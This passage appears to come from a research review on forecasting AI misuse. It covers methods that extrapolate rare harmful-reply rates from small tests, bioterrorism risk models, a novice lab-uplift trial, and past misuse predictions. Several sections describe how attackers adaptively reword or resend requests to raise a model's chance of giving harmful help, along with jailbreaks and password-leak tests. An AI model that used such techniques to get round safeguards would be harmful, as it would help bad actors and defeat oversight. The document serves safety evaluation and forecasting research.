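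Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in one test, so chance can change the forecast considerably. If the top score in 1,000 requests had been −1.6 instead of −1.5 (a p of 0.7% instead of 1.1%), the forecast for 100,000 requests would have been 3.6% instead of 8.5%.

A low top score doesn't guarantee safety, because small probabilities add up over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests had a 0.001% chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. Researchers can use the same fitted line to forecast this combined risk.

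### Accuracy on models from 2024

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. For each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals or biological agents, another AI model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 of these and forecast the highest p in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 requests.

72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst case. Of the forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by far more than a factor of ten. But many of the probabilities were so small that a 50-fold error would make no practical difference. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

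The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard whenever the forecast is above 1%. If the true worst case is 8.5% and the forecast is ten times too low, the developer releases the model without the safeguard and may learn of the problem only after someone has caused harm. If the true worst case is 0.5% and the forecast is ten times too high, the developer adds an unnecessary safeguard.

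An unbiased method would be too low half the time; this one is too low less often, so it errs on the side of caution. Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of this bias to how the method ranks the top scores, which treats them as slightly more common than they typically are. They advise against relying on the bias as a safety margin because its size varies with the test and the model, so a developer who wants a margin should add one deliberately.

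Instead of sampling many replies, most of these tests calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same help in other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each request and counted those that contained a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, while assuming that the highest p at scale would equal the highest p in the test was off by a factor of about 3. When the highest p passed 50% only in the larger set, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how often the forecast wrongly predicted that p would pass 50%.

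### Where the extrapolation breaks down

The forecasts assume that test requests and real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt to the model. They also assume that the line stays straight at larger scales, which ten points can't confirm.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that small samples can be misleading. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to change the shape of the tail of its toxicity scores, and the data passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was 30 times smaller. After correcting for the fact that toxicity scores can't exceed 1, Zhou found that the tails of all four models tested were close to the shape that a straight-line forecast requires. Two of them fell off slightly faster, which would make a forecast too high. These results are encouraging, but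 the evidence is indirect because the scores measured how toxic individual replies were, not how likely a request was to elicit them.

Even when test and real requests come from the same source, a small test can miss a rare and dangerous kind of request. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to comply with a kind of harmful prompt that occurs once in a hundred million requests. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none of these, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares forecasting from small tests to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from measurements near the surface. The comparison also shows how such a forecast can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, and measurements taken above it would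 not reveal the drop.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open-weight models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The original forecasts may have done better because one AI model had written all the requests on a subject from the same instructions, which probably made them more alike than real users' prompts. An offensive first word is a crude measure with little connection to serious misuse. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that the forecasts will be as cautious on real traffic.

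The prediction error can be much larger if the test requests and real requests come from different sources. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of scores can look almost identical by standard measures and still have arbitrarily different worst cases at a large enough scale. In one of their experiments, a model had to keep a password secret. The average squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when the test requests came only from the mildest kind of attack and the later requests came from the other kinds. A developer faces a similar problem when it tests a model on invited users and then opens it to the public.

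The forecast will usually be too low when attackers adapt. Angell and colleagues had an AI model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective rewording raised p from about one in 7 million to one in 700. An attacker can also keep resending a promising request until it succeeds. And if someone publishes a request that works, others can copy it, so a request that made up one in 100,000 during testing becomes common.

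A related method uses a small number of attack attempts to forecast success over many. According to *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), attacks differ in how quickly their success rate grows with repetition, so one that looks weaker on a single attempt can overtake a stronger one.

### Cheaper measurement of rare failures

Measuring a p of one in 10,000 by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of replies per request. Angell and colleagues reduce this number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful replies more often, sample from that version, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it:

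**p ≈ average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model / probability under unsafe model]**

Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies to match plain sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the same principle to inputs, concentrating on those most likely to cause failures. For models that fail between 0.01% and 0.1% of the time, its estimates have a standard error of about 1% of the failure rate.

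Better measurements of p make the specific-sentence shortcut unnecessary, and Angell and colleagues used theirs to forecast the worst case among unseen requests. They report reliable predictions, but the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set. They also split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both sets. Their experiment is good evidence for the measurement method but provides little evidence about whether such forecasts hold at a much larger scale.

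Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only sending prompts and reading replies. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme results, generates variations that are at least as extreme, and repeats. If it keeps the top tenth three times, and a fifth of the last group reaches the chosen threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02%.

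Eshra and colleagues tried the method on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, much newer models than those in the Anthropic study, but measured only one behaviour, excessively long replies. Their prompts were also artificial sequences of tokens, and they caution that the results don't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in real use.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) calculate lower limits on the chance that a given prompt produces a harmful reply. A lower limit can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe.

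Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They fine-tune it on many small tests paired with larger sets of requests, training it to reduce the forecast's error. In the password experiment, this cut the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. On toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the training that barely changed the model cut the squared error by a factor of about 3. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The training also needs constraints, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the main constraint, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

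### Failures of an unknown kind

All of these methods need a defined behaviour to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure that testers have never seen. The classic estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If 40 kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 4%.

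A tester who checks this estimate after every session and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop during a lucky streak. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure, and this limit remains valid however often the tester checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had found 538 kinds of failure. On average, the limit fell below 10% only after about 3,000 sessions. Even then, a developer who stopped testing could meet a new kind of failure within the first ten or so sessions after release.

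The method can also correct for differences between test requests and real ones if testers know how large those differences are. If they test a type of task ten times as often as users will request it, each new failure on that type of task counts for a tenth as much. But nobody knows before release how often attackers will send each kind of request.

After release, a developer that hosts the model can measure elicitation probabilities on real requests and refit the line as new data come in. Jones and colleagues suggest using these updates to estimate how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. The forecasts would then depend less on how well the original test matched real use, though they could still be too low if attackers change their methods.

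## How do forecasters estimate the harm people will do with a model?

Forecasters can estimate how often a model will give harmful help by replaying conversations and extrapolating from test results. But whether that help hurts anyone depends on people the developer can't observe, and for the worst harms there may be no past cases to count. Forecasters therefore extend the basic misuse calculation by breaking the path from capability to harm into steps, estimating each step from whatever evidence exists, and multiplying the estimates.

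### The chain from capability to harm

Harm requires that some people with the means to act also intend harm, attempt it, and succeed, and that the consequences are serious.

A model can affect every link in the chain that leads to harm. It widens the pool of capable people if it replaces skills that used to take years to learn. It can influence intent by making an idea more prominent, and it can lead more people to act on their intent, because people are more willing to try something they expect to work. Advice and troubleshooting raise the chance of success, and better planning can make a successful attempt more damaging. Most tests measure only the effect on the chance of success, and usually only part of that effect. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, stresses that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain.

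*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) sorts the evidence about a possible misuse into three stages. The first is plausibility, or whether the model can do the harmful task even once. Testers posing as attackers can investigate this before release. The second is performance, or how well the model does the task compared with other methods, including human effort. The third is observed use, or whether people really misuse the model this way. Evidence of this comes from monitoring and investigations, which miss people who hide well, and it would come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

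Forecasters of cyberattacks can consult decades of incident records. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), nothing similar exists for biology, because the base rate of sophisticated modern biological attacks is effectively zero. Estimating harm from past incidents is therefore especially difficult for bioterrorism.

### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that an individual or a group of up to five people will deliberately cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model has six factors:

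**expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D**

The table gives Righetti's central estimates for today and for a future in which AI systems help with both laboratory work and planning. Where a cell has three values, they are for people with a PhD in laboratory biology, people with a science or engineering degree, and everyone else.

| Factor | Today | With AI help | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
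| A: people with the education and money | 150,000 / 20 million / 200 million | Same | High |
| L: share who could do the laboratory work | 20% / 1% / 0.1% | 40% / 11% / 1% | Low |
| O: share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles | 67% / 33% / 33% | Same | Medium |
| R: people per million who would try in a given year | 0.3 / 0.03 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.06 / 0.02 | Low |
| E: chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Same | Low |
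| D: deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | Same | High |

(The summary table in the original labels O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the detailed estimates show that it is the share who succeed.)

For the PhDs, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 capable people. If 0.3 per million of them try each year, the chance of an attack is about 0.6% a year. The graduates add 0.2% and everyone else 0.07%, for a total of nearly 0.9%. One attack in five becomes an epidemic, so the annual risk of an epidemic is about 0.17%. Righetti used a range for each factor instead of a single value. Thousands of random draws from those ranges gave a median risk of 0.15%, with 90% of the results between 0.02% and 1.4%.

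With AI help, the same multiplication gives 1.4%, and Righetti's simulation gives 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. In the central estimates, PhDs account for about 70% of the risk today but less than 20% with AI help, because graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one and gain far more from that help.

Some of the increase comes from more people trying, rather than from greater ability. Righetti doubles the rate at which people without a PhD try, because people who expect to succeed may be more likely to make an attempt. Without that doubling, the estimated risk in the AI scenario would be 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so about 40% of it depends on a judgement about motives, for which there is almost no data.

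Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages over centuries in which most years would have no such deaths and a rare year would have millions. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar, with the annual risk of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. This agreement makes arithmetic errors and obvious blunders less likely, but it is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, because the reviewers had seen Righetti's analysis.

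### Reference classes for events without precedent

Only two of the six factors have plentiful data. Education statistics and wealth surveys show how many people have the training and money, and the history of natural pandemics indicates how many might die. For the other four, Righetti combines interviews and surveys with reference classes from other fields, some far from biology.

To estimate how many people would get past the practical obstacles, Righetti looked at other difficult crimes. Of 32 plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War, two injured their target (6%). Of 23 elaborate robberies, 18 succeeded (78%). Righetti treats the assassination rate as a lower bound, because presidents have exceptional protection, and the robbery rate as an upper bound, because the robbers were well resourced and the sample probably favours famous successes. A third approach uses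 a 30% failure rate from engineering for each new and complex task, which gives about a 24% chance of completing four such tasks in a row (0.7⁴). These comparisons rule out little more than extreme values.

Righetti estimates that, of people who put in a month of effort, about a third would last three months and 8% would last a year. How soon people give up on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions served as a rough check. Combined with a survey of experts, these estimates imply that 63% of the successes among graduates would come from people who kept going for at least a year. A model would therefore have to help people who now quit within three to six months before it could greatly raise the total.

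The method has a trap that reference classes can't remove. If a procedure has 14 steps and a 3% chance of error at each, multiplying gives a 65% chance of finishing without a mistake. But someone who has got ten steps right is probably skilled, and more likely than average to get the eleventh right. The same applies between links. People who can do the laboratory work are also likely to be better than average at planning, so the correct calculation is

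**P(both) = P(laboratory success) × P(practical success, given laboratory success)**

Multiplying two averages for the general population gives too low an estimate. Righetti adjusts for this using judgement rather than a formula, to keep the model simple.

Forecasters' evidence is weakest on intent. Past attempts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, and a comparison with presidential assassination attempts suggests 0.1. Survey answers went as high as 100, which Righetti suspects reflects a misreading of the question. Public records also miss plots that failed early. For attacks with one toxin, they show about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, while some specialists told Righetti that the true figure was above ten. An error of that size would make the final risk estimate wrong by the same factor,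 even if every other estimate were accurate. Security agencies may have better data on intent, but an AI company can't get such data by testing its model.

### Expert forecasts conditional on capability

Instead of building the chain explicitly, forecasters can ask experts how much the total risk would change if AI reached a stated level. The answer is a conditional forecast, one that assumes something else happens. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters answered such questions.

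The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of how to troubleshoot experiments. The generalists gave similar answers. These figures cover accidents and state programmes as well as lone attackers, so they aren't directly comparable with Righetti's.

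The experts also thought safeguards would work. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two measures were also in place. The first is that AI companies keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). The second is that major economies require sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the two measures together would remove about 90% of the added risk. However, no one has observed that effect, and the first measure would have to cover every developer of a sufficiently capable model. It might not hold for long, because open-weight models follow the frontier closely.

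In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected no model to match the top team until after 2030. But when the researchers had virologists take the test to compare scores, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top team by April 2025.

This error affects the baseline too. If a forecaster's numbers are consistent, the 0.3% is an average over futures with and without the capability. A forecaster who gives 1.5% with the capability and 0.3% overall can't think the capability is more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Once a model has passed the test, that forecaster's overall estimate should rise to about 1.5%.

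Experts don't seem to have raised their estimate to 1.5% after o3 passed the test. A few months later, the institute ran another survey of 77 experts and superforecasters, and their median for a very similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The two groups weren't the same, and some respondents may not have known about o3's result. But people may also have stopped regarding the test as a sign of danger once a model had passed it and nothing terrible had followed. In that case, a company that had planned its response around the 1.5% would be relying on an estimate the experts no longer held.

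### A trial that tested the forecasters

The second survey asked about something much easier to check, the result of a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site was running. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the help under study, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks relevant to making a virus. Of these, 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks.

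*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the outcome with the median predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, made before the results were known. The last two columns here can be calculated from the first two.

| | Success without a language model | Success with one | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
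|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 | +15 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 | +8 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | +10 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 | −1.4 |

Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and the biosecurity experts' medians fell between theirs and the virologists'. The virologists were furthest off, although they knew the work best. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner with no teacher.

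The actual percentages come from only five successes in one group and four in the other. Four out of 77 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, which is well below the overall forecast of 27% and slightly below the superforecasters' 16%. The ratio is much less certain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every group's expected ratio. The virologists' expected ratio is the closest to the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated by pooling all the tasks, so the virologists may have misjudged novices much more than they misjudged AI.

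For the risk chain, the difference in percentage points matters more, because it determines how many additional people become capable. A rough 95% interval for this difference is −9 to +6. All three expected gains in the table and the 10-point gain in Righetti's AI scenario are above that range. The mid-2025 models had therefore probably not reached that threshold, though it applies to a longer and more complete task.

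The trial also gives some evidence that the models helped. Participants who had them got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps and had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The pooled estimate gives an 86% probability that the models helped at least somewhat with a typical task.

The ranking of the forecasters is also uncertain. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the two expert groups combined. When they repeatedly resampled their data at random, the three groups stayed in the same order in more than three-quarters of the samples, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. They also scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, and the top 15 forecasters were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If the groups had been equally good, about three of the 15 would have been virologists.

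After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with a model and 5% without. That fivefold uplift only about doubled their median estimate, to 0.7%. It makes sense that the overall risk would rise less than laboratory success, because laboratory skill is one of several things needed to cause an outbreak and many possible outbreaks don't involve novices.

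### Newer models and later trials

Trials of this kind can't keep up with releases. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and helped with the trial, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers can repeat for every model. The proposal covers only releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

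The result may already be out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported on a new analysis of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the core tasks began with a choice that required only analysis on a computer. The original data suggested that 56 people in the model group had chosen correctly and only 12 of them had then succeeded at the bench, so lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination that could work. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41%, not 21%, and bad advice from the models explained part of the failure.

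Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If all 60 people who reached the choice had made it correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes in that task instead of 12. That figure may be too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Still, it suggests that models could quickly contribute more without getting any better at teaching physical skills.

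After seeing the 2025 result, forecasters expected little growth. Their median prediction for a repeat of the trial was 7% success with a model in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Nobody has yet published a repeat that could test these predictions, and Rodriguez and colleagues still describe uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

The other available trials test easier tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code at a computer, and access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The reported figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds; accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies since 2023, this study had 57 novices and used models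 of the same generation as the laboratory trial. The difference between the two results is therefore due mostly to the tasks rather than to better AI.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more recent trial. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developer gave novices five hours to write a plan using either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. The trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and it included no laboratory work. It was designed to test whether Beam would add to the risk from a model people could already use, which is a sensible question for a release decision. It didn't measure how much either model helps beyond what the internet alone provides, and a good plan is only a small part of what it takes to cause harm.

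### Too slow on capability, too quick on uplift

Superforecasters did best at predicting the trial, but they have a poor record on AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who writes about AI and made some of the forecasts, predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% in September.

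Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed a survey about where AI would stand at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 percentage points, on a cybersecurity test. As in Todd's examples, the forecasts that missed were mostly too low. But they covered only one year, while most of Todd's examples cover longer periods, which give an underestimated growth rate more time to compound.

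People can underestimate how soon a model will pass a test and also overestimate what passing it will do in the world, as the biology forecasts show. Models matched the virologists more than five years earlier than respondents expected, but forecasters then overestimated how much models of that generation would help novices in the laboratory, expecting them to more than double novices' success. Todd's review partly fits this pattern, since most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Forecasters can also underestimate real-world effects. Todd reports that 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, while most forecasters had expected 4%.

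The two errors partly cancel in an overall forecast. Suppose someone gives a model a 20% chance of passing a test by a certain date, and expects ten additional successes per hundred novices if it passes and none otherwise. The overall forecast is then two additional successes. If the model passes and the real gain is two, that forecast was right for the wrong reasons. But a safety team that sees the model pass will switch to the conditional forecast of ten, which is five times too high. The opposite mistake is to apply the low gain measured in one trial to models released a year later.

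### Whom to ask

The record doesn't support relying on one kind of forecaster for the whole chain. The superforecasters' results may be mixed because they tend to expect less change than other people do, which would help them when AI turns out less useful than expected and hurt them when it improves quickly. Caution about AI can't fully explain their success with the trial, because they also came closest for the group without language models. A repeat of the trial in which newer models helped a great deal would better test their judgement about uplift.

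For now, it makes sense to divide the work. AI specialists are better at predicting when a capability will arrive, though even their dates should be moved earlier. Superforecasters are modestly better at estimating how well ordinary people will do with a model. Virologists did poorly at that, but forecasters still need domain experts to identify the obstacles and the tests relevant to them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends including specialists in biological weapons and biodefence, as well as training in calibration (matching stated probabilities to how often events happen).

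How forecasters work together also affects their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts investigate a question, discuss it, and estimate a value with a range, and then combines their estimates. The experts do this for several levels of AI capability, so that forecasters can use a new test result to find a value for each link in the chain. Discussion and evidence seem to narrow disagreement, though agreement doesn't make the estimates right. In the survey about the Active Site trial, the middle half of the first risk estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. The range was much narrower once people had seen the result and one another's forecasts.

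Some researchers have begun using language models to simulate the experts, which would be far cheaper. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records interest in this approach and concern about how little evidence supports it. Before anyone relies on simulated experts, researchers could test them by having them predict the results of uplift trials in advance, as the human forecasters did.

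## How have past predictions of misuse turned out?

Forecasters misjudged the outcome of the novice laboratory trial, but they had given numbers in advance, so the size of their error was clear. Most public warnings about misuse have included no numbers and often no dates. Scoring them fairly requires judging the type, timing and scale of misuse separately. One view is that forecasters get the type right but the timing and scale wrong.

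### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that continued text a user typed in, and withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) named four possible misuses: writing misleading news, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. The list also included "other applications we can't yet anticipate", so any misuse would have fit it. OpenAI gave no date for when these misuses would occur, but withholding the model implied that the danger was close.

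Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. The critics thought the model was nothing special and saw no reason to hold it back.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. When it published the second-largest version in August, OpenAI (2019) warned that malicious use of that version could change its plan to release the largest. It released the largest in November, after seeing people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

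This finding is weak evidence about the model OpenAI had feared, because OpenAI didn't release the largest version to the public until the day it published the finding. In a survey, people gave that version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one before. The August version was therefore a reasonable stand-in, but by then it had been public for less than three months. Staged release can also fail. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

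The critics were right about GPT-2 in 2019. Even on familiar topics, only about half of its samples were reasonable, which made it a poor tool for spammers. But OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its longer report on the release, also warned that an easy-to-use public interface could set off misuse at a time that was hard to predict. ChatGPT provided such an interface in 2022, and OpenAI has since reported cases of all four types of misuse it listed in 2019.

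### AI-written influence operations

An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway a target audience's opinions. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on a 2021 workshop of 30 experts and listed seven ways language models might change such operations. There might be more propagandists, a larger role for hired firms, and bigger campaigns. Existing tactics might become cheaper, and new ones might appear, such as chatbots that argue with people one to one. Messages might become more persuasive, and also harder to discover because propagandists would no longer need to copy and paste the same text. The list included no dates or amounts. The paper's only high-confidence judgement was that language models would be useful to propagandists in some way.

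OpenAI's reports on the accounts it bans are one way to check these predictions. In May 2024, it described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, which mostly used its models to write posts and comments. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) explained that none scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates an operation's impact from 1 (confined to one community or platform) to 6 (leading to a policy response or violence). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) likewise found that a Chinese campaign against American data centres showed no meaningful spread beyond its own activity.

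Then in October 2026 OpenAI gave its first 5, to a Russian operation, because there was evidence that politicians in several countries had publicly responded to it. An Iranian operation scored 4. It had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*.

The score describes the whole operation, not what the model added, so a rise from 2 to 5 in less than two and a half years does not by itself show rapid growth in AI propaganda. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees, who seem not to have known whom they worked for, produced most of the original content. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, according to Fakti.bg's *Iranian and Russian networks used ChatGPT for propaganda* (2026). Those reports are unreliable, because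 the operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for. The article also quotes OpenAI's remark that both the Iranian and Russian operations resembled sophisticated ones from before AI.

The evidence is strongest for the prediction that existing tactics would become cheaper. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes groups fitting AI into their existing routines rather than building new ones around it. OpenAI thought the Iranian operation looked like the work of a hired commercial firm, which fits the prediction about outsourcing.

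The prediction that propaganda would be harder to discover has held up less well, at least for people who use a hosted model. In one case, ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the same user had asked it to edit status reports, which revealed a much larger operation. In August 2026, some AI-written posts led OpenAI to a Russian network whose website hadn't been written by OpenAI's models, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*. But OpenAI's reports cover only the operations it caught, so they can't show whether AI has made others harder to find.

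### Company threat reports as evidence

The number of operations a company reports is the number that exist multiplied by the share it detects and the share of those it publishes. Suppose it detects 10% of 50 operations one year and half of 20 the next. If it publishes everything it detects, its reported count rises from five to ten while the true number falls by 60%. Outsiders don't know either share, so they can't tell from the reports whether the number of propagandists has grown.

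Each company sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a probable Russian group had used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October 2026 operations. It also has a stake in some of the cases it reports. The Chinese campaign in its June report opposed building data centres, which OpenAI needs, and appeared connected to a network that spread false claims about OpenAI.

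Threat reports are good evidence that someone has used a model in a particular way, but weak evidence of how common that use is, especially on models whose developers publish no such reports.

### Election deepfakes in 2024

According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), the 2024 US presidential election was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts warned that deepfakes could flood it. Deepfakes are realistic fabricated images, audio or video of real people. The warnings seemed to be confirmed early that year, when voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice.

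Tuquero (2024) reported in *‘Not the AI election’* that the predicted flood of AI-generated election misinformation did not occur. False claims about voting machines and mail-in ballots did spread widely, but mostly through ordinary text posts and images or video taken out of context. Huo (2024) reported in *How AI has been used this campaign cycle* that campaigns and their supporters used AI mainly for memes and visual commentary. For example, after Donald Trump repeated a false claim about Haitian immigrants eating pets, AI images of him protecting animals spread on social media. Few viewers could have mistaken these for photographs, so the warnings were partly wrong about the type of misuse as well as its scale.

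The US Department of Homeland Security more modestly predicted that Russia, Iran and China would try to use AI to influence the election. Straight Arrow's *OpenAI* reports this prediction and an estimate by the company Clarity that deepfakes and similar material had increased by 900% in a year. Both could be true without a flood of deepfakes, because attempts can fail and a tenfold rise from a low base can still leave a small number.

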